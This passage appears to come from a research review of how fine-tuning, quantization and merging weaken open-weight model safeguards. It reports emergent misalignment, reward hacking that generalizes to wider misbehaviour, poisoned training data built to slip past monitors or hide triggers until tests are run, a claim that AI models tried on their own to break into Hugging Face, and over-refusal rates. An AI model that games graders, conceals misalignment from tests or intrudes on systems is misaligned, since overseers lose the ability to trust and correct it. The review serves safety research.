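*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large differences in safety results after changes to the training setup that should hardly matter. If this finding holds, many of the measured differences between a modified model and its original, or between two repair methods, may be mostly noise.

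The same Canadian group ran a larger follow-up experiment. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless data sets, with four adapter settings each, and saved a copy after each of five training passes. They then asked each of the 400 copies 1,840 harmful questions.

Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and rarer afterwards. By the end, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as at the start, and a Qwen model with 4 billion was safer. Only the smallest Llama model was less safe on average. Qi and colleagues and the SafeTune team both measured after a single pass, so the earlier figures may show the damage near its peak. Developers usually keep the copy that does best at the task, which in this experiment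 was generally the last one.

Some of the measured harm came from scoring errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, one Qwen model answered many safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A second automatic judge, which checks whether the model complied instead of whether the answer is harmful, led to different conclusions than Llama Guard did.

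The number of prompts limits precision as well. If two models each give harmful answers to about 5% of 330 prompts, the margin of error on the difference between them is about three points, so a derivative that scores two points worse may be no less safe. Llama 2's rise from one harmful answer to 53 and the drop of 64.5 points are both far larger than that margin. The objection undermines rankings of models with similar scores, but not the finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can seriously weaken refusals.

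### What quantization does

Quantization only rounds the weights, so it does not systematically push the model toward answering everything. The random changes in *Lost in Refusal* suggest that its average effect on refusals should be small, and at 8 and 4 bits it mostly is.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested how often models refuse 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Across all models, the refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. The rates of individual models changed much more. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points, while that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, from the same family, fell by 15.2 points. None of the changes at 8 bits was statistically significant.

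Reviews of earlier research disagree about whether safety usually declines. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes some loss of safety as the general rule, but mentions cases in which 4-bit versions did as well as the originals or better. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) concludes that the direction of the change varies between models and methods. It also notes that individual answers can change while the average stays the same.

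*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) shows how large this hidden change can be. The study compressed something other than the weights, namely the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens as it writes. Its numbers don't carry over directly to the quantized files on the Hub, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The models answered 320 harmful requests:

| Model | Refusals at 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits | Refusals lost at 4 bits |
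|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 13.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 34.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 18.4% | 20.2% |

The last column is the share of the original refusals that turned into compliance. Mistral 7B refused 114 requests at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it complied with 23 of those and refused 16 it had previously answered, for a total of 107 refusals. At 2 bits, refusals collapsed in all five models.

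An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone quantizes it. For both reasons, a publisher who compresses a model should test the compressed file itself, even if the original tested well.

### What merging does

There is less evidence on merging, and the effect depends on which models are merged. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten merges, each combining two of five Llama 2 models that had been tuned for different tasks. The merges complied with almost no plain harmful requests. The five models had inherited their safety training from the same original model, and averaging their weights preserved it.

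Merging a chat model with a model that never had safety training can weaken its safety behavior. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) combined the chat versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B with their own base models in varying proportions. As the share of the base model grew, scores on a test of toxic text dropped to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. This supports the idea that safety training changes a model's behavior but has little effect on its knowledge.

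The team argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. But base models are often bad at following instructions, and a merge could be less safe if it combines the chat model's skill at following them with weaker refusals.

Merging can also undo damage. If W is an original weight matrix and fine-tuning adds the change Δ, a merge that gives the fine-tuned model the share λ produces

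(1 − λ)W + λ(W + Δ) = W + λΔ

so a merge with λ = 0.25 keeps a quarter of the change. The experiment in *Lost in Refusal* included exactly this case. A quarter of the update raised the rate of harmful answers in Korean by 4.0 points on average over three runs, compared with 14.1 points for the full update in one run. Merging back toward the original thus removed much of the damage, along with much of whatever the fine-tune had learned. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports other successful repairs of this kind and advises testing each merged model separately, since its safety may vary with what it can do.

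### Emergent misalignment

Weakened refusals matter only when someone asks for something harmful, but fine-tuning can also cause harm without such a request. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported on models fine-tuned on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes, the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave almost none.

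Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second control suggested that the model was learning about the intention behind the code. An assistant that secretly sabotages a user's program is malicious, so it would behave badly elsewhere too.

Researchers soon reproduced the effect in smaller models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used three new kinds of training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier small models. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with half a billion parameters. Training a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest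 possible rank, was enough to produce it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers.

In the model trained on dangerous sports, 90% of the misaligned answers weren't about sport. But the usual tests count bad answers without directly measuring how varied they are, as *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* acknowledges. A model that misbehaves in many ways can therefore get the same score as one that repeats a single fault.

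Training on rewards may have a similar result. Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, satisfying the grader without doing the work, then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check this on Claude, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and found some of the effect.

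Some replications are less clear. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), training on insecure code produced misaligned answers in only 1.8% to 5.3% of cases, with wide margins of error. The educational version of the same code, which was harmless in the original study, produced them in 4.5% to 8.0% of cases. If this result holds up, the original explanation about intentions needs revising.

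*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and calls the phenomenon brittle. The researchers made models misaligned, and a few good examples at first seemed to fix them permanently. But the good and bad examples differed in length, and once the lengths were matched, the models switched between good and bad behavior depending on the latest training data. Many groups can produce emergent misalignment, but its size depends heavily on details of the data, so one careless coding data set is unlikely to give a chatbot a 20% rate of malicious answers.

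### Training data that passes inspection

Developers often reuse one another's data sets, and sensible ones check them for harmful examples before training. Two studies from late 2026 show how that check can fail.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues instructed Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practice against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play. Anthropic designed the experiment to favor the attacker, and it has other defenses besides screening, whereas an ordinary developer who downloads a data set from the Hub may have only screening.

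The second study found that the effect of a data set can depend on the other data used in training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, still answered everyone in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German but did not use German with anyone else.

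They found the same pattern in four quite different settings:

| Hidden behavior | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking German to Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona for Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers under a particular instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading marked digits as 7, in a small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with the German. The easiest solution is to connect it with the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, and that leaves the name. The share of the behavior that appears when someone mentions Michael is

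L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to change the model's reaction to the task and to the name through training. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%.

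The misalignment result is the smallest but the most relevant to safety. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a grading script under an instruction to do so. Developers sometimes add such an instruction on purpose, hoping the model will connect the cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. When 20% of the examples were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under the instruction but only 4.5% of the time under a normal one. The lower rate was about the same as the untrained model's, so a safety test with normal instructions would have missed the problem.

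The clean data worked best when they closely resembled the poisoned data. With Alpaca as the clean data instead, the misalignment rate was 9.7%, and with mathematics problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with the poisoned data alone. All the language experiments used two small models and data that the researchers had constructed, so it isn't known how often this happens by accident. Clarke and colleagues suggest it could happen through distillation from several specialist models, a method DeepSeek and Moonshot use. If one specialist had an unwanted trait, the others' answers could act as the clean data, and the student model might show the trait only in that specialist's field.

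### What honest developers can do, and what it costs

The simplest precaution is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on Alpaca. Without safety examples, fine-tuning raised the model's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 500 safety examples reduced the rate to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 22.1%, so more than half of the increase remained in both cases.

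This kind of training also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B trained this way refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also over 20% of harmless prompts with alarming wording. That could make a medical or legal assistant much less useful, because its users often have to ask about poisons or crimes.

Other methods restrict how training may change the weights. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes penalizing changes to the first few tokens of an answer, where most of the refusal behavior is. SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe, subtracts a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to find the directions in which safety training moved them. If an adapter's change to a layer points too far from these directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with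 the part that lies along them. This takes no extra data or training, but the developer needs both sets of weights. *RefusalGuard* also preserves refusals better than ordinary LoRA, but performs slightly worse on the task.

A developer can also choose the training examples more carefully. *SAFE-DRIFT* selects those that should improve performance on the task with the fewest side effects. In one medical experiment, most of the useful examples also risked degrading the model's other behavior, so leaving them out reduced accuracy somewhat.

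These precautions can also hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three of them on models trained with misaligned data: diluting the data with harmless examples, training afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and adding an instruction that asks for the bad behavior. Each made the models look safe in standard tests, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts, for example, should therefore test the finished file with some safety questions in that format and in the language customers will use.

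## How much harm do modified models do in practice?

The best-documented harm from modified open-weight models is child sexual abuse imagery, which people make with altered image generators. People have also deliberately removed the safeguards from thousands of language models that anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models can now carry out long simulated cyberattacks. But little public evidence connects a modified language model to a particular crime, and for some kinds of cyberattack, the original model may be almost as useful to an attacker as a modified one.

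### How many models have had their safeguards removed

The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company, which works on AI security, searched the Hugging Face Hub for models and data sets published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms and also went through everything that 15 prolific publishers had posted. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 repositories that turned up:

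| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Models whose safeguards someone removed on purpose | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Data sets for harmful training | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |

Without the data sets and false matches, the total is 12,182 models, or roughly half a percent of all models on the Hub at the time. About two thirds of them are compressed copies, so the number of people who removed a model's safeguards is much smaller. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 publishers who had done so, and 61% of them had published only one such model.

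Two studies from 2025 that 10a Labs cites found 8,608 and about 11,000 models of this kind. All three counts used different methods, so the totals don't show how fast the number grew. The monthly figures from 10a Labs show growth better. People published about 89 newly modified models a month until late 2025, when new software automated most of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

These numbers could be wrong in either direction. Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, so the share of mistakes is unknown. A keyword search also finds mainly models whose publishers advertise the modification. It misses private copies, models on other platforms such as ModelScope, and models whose safeguards were weakened by accident. Even advertised models don't always comply with unsafe requests. The compliance rate was 74.1% in the study that found 8,608 models.

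10a Labs counted repositories rather than downloads. Most model repositories on the Hub have had fewer than 200 downloads, and the same is probably true of these. The company also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend a model without safeguards. It classed 411 (25%) as plainly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could have lawful or harmful uses, and the largest group of projects was general chatbots. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or about seven per project.

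The number of new projects began to rise in mid-2025, months before the number of newly modified models jumped. Projects increased as modified models became easier to install, so uploads to the Hub are a poor guide to how much people use these models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually test how often the released version refuses harmful requests, although an attacker can retrain it. They therefore did the hostile fine-tuning themselves on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and kept the resulting weights private.

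The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges.

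OpenAI compared the results with a level of ability it calls High. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 below High, so it used o3 as a reference point.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than an updated DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from no longer refusing requests and from using the browser.

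The hacking version hardly improved. The original gpt-oss hadn't refused any of these tasks, so removing its refusals didn't help. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. None of the models, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but a hacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

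OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

OpenAI wanted to release the model and was judging its own work, which is a reason for caution. But the study's design was demanding, and Wallace and colleagues described several ways they could have underestimated the danger. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't retrain the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of its pre-training data. The comparison with other open-weight models, however, made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, because only gpt-oss was given hostile training. The other models would probably have scored higher with the same training.

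The conclusion applies to a model from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What governments found in stronger models

In 2026 two government institutes tested much more capable open-weight models. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, because defenders can use that time to prepare. The table gives closed models that did about as well as each open one in AISI's tests:

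| Open-weight model | Release | Comparable closed model | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 |

The first two rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and are based on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, so AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that the lag has changed little since July, but that open models have become much more capable.

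Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the weights. The model still matched one of the strongest closed models from four months earlier. Outsiders can't tell how much more capable it would have been with the removed data, because they have no version trained on that data to compare it with.

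The two institutes also tested the earlier Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average.

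The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Real attacks would often be harder, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

CAISI's estimates of overall ability put open models further behind than public test scores suggest. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) places GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Some of CAISI's test questions are secret, so no laboratory could have trained on them. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a well-known set of science questions, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%, but scored 41.7% to Opus's 60.7% on CAISI's private programming test.

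CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as released, with its refusals intact, and calls the results on misuse a lower bound. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits and stated no malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting such tasks either. An attacker therefore gains little by removing these models' refusals if the work looks like ordinary security research.

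In biology, by contrast, GLM-5.2 still refuses some sensitive questions, so someone who removed those refusals would get more from it. It answered such questions more often than the American models CAISI tested but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not test a version with the safeguards removed, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of GLM-5.2. The worst case after hostile fine-tuning is therefore less well known for GLM-5.2 than for the much weaker gpt-oss.

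### Harm that investigators have traced

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of research on AI risks, says that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common AI tools for making sexual abuse imagery. This is direct evidence of what offenders use, whereas a test score only shows what they could do. But it concerns image generators, so it can't show how much harm the thousands of modified language models on the Hub have done.

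The evidence on cyberattacks is recent and doesn't show whether anyone had modified the models. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Those resellers sell access to models that run on a company's servers. The NCSC didn't say how many attacks used each, so nobody can calculate the open models' share from its report.

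According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. The software was faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Some of the victims were still important. One of the hacking programs was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

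Price may matter as much as ability. At the prices AISI compared, one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as Opus, but an attacker who tries thousands of badly defended targets may prefer 70 runs with DeepSeek to one with Opus for about the same money. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared models only by test scores, and they acknowledged that this left out how easy a model is to run.

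Fraud is harder to trace to a modified model. 10a Labs found software designed for fraud among the malicious projects on GitHub, and cites research on underground markets whose members remove safeguards from open-weight models. This is evidence that criminals want such models, but a fake bank email doesn't show which model wrote it or whether the original model would have written it too.

Some frequently cited results measure only potential harm. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help to someone who claimed to be preparing an attack. The models were answering test questions, and nobody carried out an attack with their help.

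In biology, a 2025 laboratory study found that language models didn't give novices the help that many people had feared. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak et al., 2026) reports on a new analysis, by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, while models from 2026 were more accurate. The study didn't concern modified models, but the new analysis makes its result less reassuring. If the novices failed partly because of bad advice, better models could help them more, modified or not.

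Public records probably understate the misuse of open models. A company that runs a closed model can examine its logs, ban a user and publish a report, as OpenAI has done. When someone runs a model at home, no company has those logs. We therefore can't tell from the number of documented cases whether criminals use open or closed models more. Few investigators have publicly traced harm to modified language models, but that doesn't prove the models have done little harm.

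### The argument about marginal risk

Defenders of open releases usually argue that what matters is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss. If an attacker can already download a model that is just as useful for biology, withholding another one does not protect anyone. Comparing a model with what is already available also prevents a double standard, since a model's ability to explain something dangerous matters less if a library book explains it equally well.

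The argument is sound for a single decision, but developers who apply it repeatedly can approve a series of releases that together add a lot of risk. Suppose each new open model is 3% more useful to an attacker than the last. Each increase looks small, but after 20 of them the best model is about 1.8 times (1.03²⁰) as useful as the first. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

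Two laboratories can also each use the other's release as an excuse. For example, one permissive model might raise expected annual harm from 10 units to 15, while a second, equally capable model would add nothing further. If both laboratories release, each can truthfully say that its model made no difference given the other's, although the two together added five units. A rule that applies to one developer at a time can't address this, which is one reason governments might set a common limit instead.

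Open-weight releases also reduce the value of other companies' precautions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that a handful of very capable closed models have the strongest safeguards against dangerous biological requests. These safeguards provide little security in practice if people can turn to an equally capable open model that answers the same requests. A laboratory that uses existing open models as its baseline treats this loss as given, even though other laboratories' releases caused it.

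People often reply that users can trick closed models into answering too. Artzi accepts that closed models' refusals aren't foolproof, but compares open models to a pistol left on the table and closed models to one locked in a cabinet. A closed model's developer can also fix weaknesses and cut off users. AISI stresses that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public.

If another laboratory would have released an equally capable model four months later, a release mainly brings the danger forward by four months. That could still do harm if defenders needed those months to repair their systems. An estimate of harm made on the day of release may also become too low, since people can later find better ways to modify the weights or combine the model with other software.

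If a similar open model already exists, a new release adds less risk, but it also adds less benefit for researchers and defenders. A developer who weighs only the marginal harm of a release against the full benefits of openness is making an inconsistent comparison.

### How open weights help safety

Open weights let outsiders test a model without relying on its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the Hub and ran it on its own servers, so the developer, Z.ai, couldn't watch the tests or substitute a different version. Before Kimi K3's weights were public, the hosting arrangements limited the two institutes to a small selection of tests. CAISI has also tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, but it needed the companies' cooperation to do so.

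Much safety research requires the weights themselves. For example, researchers had to alter Llama and Qwen to learn how easily fine-tuning weakens refusals. AISI says its Model Transparency team depends on open-weight models for some of its work. Its October 2026 study of protein models, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, examined whether a safeguard would survive fine-tuning, which researchers can't test through a chat window. Artzi calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own.

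Outsiders also use fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safeguards, to turn open models into safety tools. WildGuard, which researchers at Ai2 and several universities released in 2024, is a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned to recognize harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. A small company can run such a classifier alongside its chatbot without sending customers' messages to anyone else.

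Defenders also use open models during attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026, models from OpenAI, a closed-model developer, tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to help fend them off. Defenders often have to study the exploits that attackers use, and a closed service may block their requests or require them to send confidential data to another company.

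Some of these benefits do not require releasing the most capable models. Many of the fine-tuning experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A laboratory could support much of this work by releasing small models or by giving selected researchers private access to larger ones. Independent audits and defense against current attacks are stronger reasons to release the newest weights, but attackers would also want those weights most.

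## Can safeguards be made to survive modification?

No published safeguard has survived everything researchers have tried on it. Leaving dangerous subjects out of the pre-training data has worked best so far, but the protection lasts only until someone supplies the missing information. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few dozen to a few hundred steps of further training. Developers can also restrict who gets the weights and when, but most such restrictions reduce the help they get from outsiders.

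### What a safeguard has to withstand

The developer of an open-weight model can add safeguards only before releasing it, and anyone who modifies it afterwards has the complete weights and as many attempts as they like. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have withdrawn the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in this way, because people keep the copies they download.

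With enough data and computing power, a modifier can restore any ability, if necessary by training a new model. A safeguard can therefore only raise the price. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a study from the AI company Reflection, express the goal as two conditions. If θ₀ is the original model and θ the safeguarded one, they are, slightly simplified:

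U(θ₀) − U(θ) ≤ ε

H(a(θ)) ≤ τ for every modification a that costs no more than B

U measures the model's useful abilities and H the harmful one. The developer chooses ε, the loss of usefulness it will accept, and τ, the maximum harmful ability it will tolerate. B is the modifier's budget, and a safeguard is stronger the larger B can get before the second condition fails. People download open-weight models in order to change them, so legitimate fine-tuning must also still work at roughly the normal cost, a condition these formulas leave out.

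Researchers usually count the budget in training steps, each of which updates the weights once after a batch of examples. This is a rough measure, since someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run 5,000 at little extra cost.

### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

A model can't repeat what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biology that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Their filter works in three steps:

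1. A language model draws up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the sensitive subjects.
2. A simple program searches all the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents contain too few of them to matter and stay in.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads the rest and removes those that are really about the sensitive subjects.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word search flagged, more than 8% of the total.

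O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. To see how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge, they trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defenses added after pre-training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, so a developer is unlikely to bring it back by accident.

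The barrier to this attack is low in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's pre-training data, and the attack took 17 hours on two graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data would be harder to get than computing time. The data set and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material should be harder to collect. But nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

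The filter also fails when the information is in the prompt. On 1,000 questions that came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Someone could therefore get around the filter by connecting the model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles how the model processes harmful text, stopped the models from answering from the passage, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. This matters less for information that a person can find without the model, because the model then adds less.

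Filtering seems to work better for precise scientific facts than for general behavior. For example, models trained without toxic text aren't consistently harder to make toxic. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since the two rely on much of the same knowledge. They also point out that the filtering OpenAI tested on gpt-oss was ineffective.

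### Finer filters and stronger suppression

Deleting whole documents from training data also removes useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens related to medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering only made it as poor as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology and hardly affected other subjects.

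The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned. The token filter's advantage was much smaller when the model was later taught medicine. Undoing the filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a standard method of removing knowledge after training.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made filtered models actively worse at medicine during pre-training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights so that the model predicted the removed medical documents less well. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers it then took to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

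| Defense | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, DETER was 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone. But a graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations a second can process the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo DETER in about four minutes, compared with about 12 seconds to undo filtering alone.

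These numbers seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose filter withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, probably mainly because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how such papers are written, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts. "20 times harder" is also difficult to interpret without knowing the starting point.

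The trend with size is more encouraging, since the larger DETER models took more tokens to restore. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning restored their ability with viral proteins, but the larger models needed more of it, and it made all of them worse at other proteins. The most capable open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than any of these, and nobody has published such a test on one.

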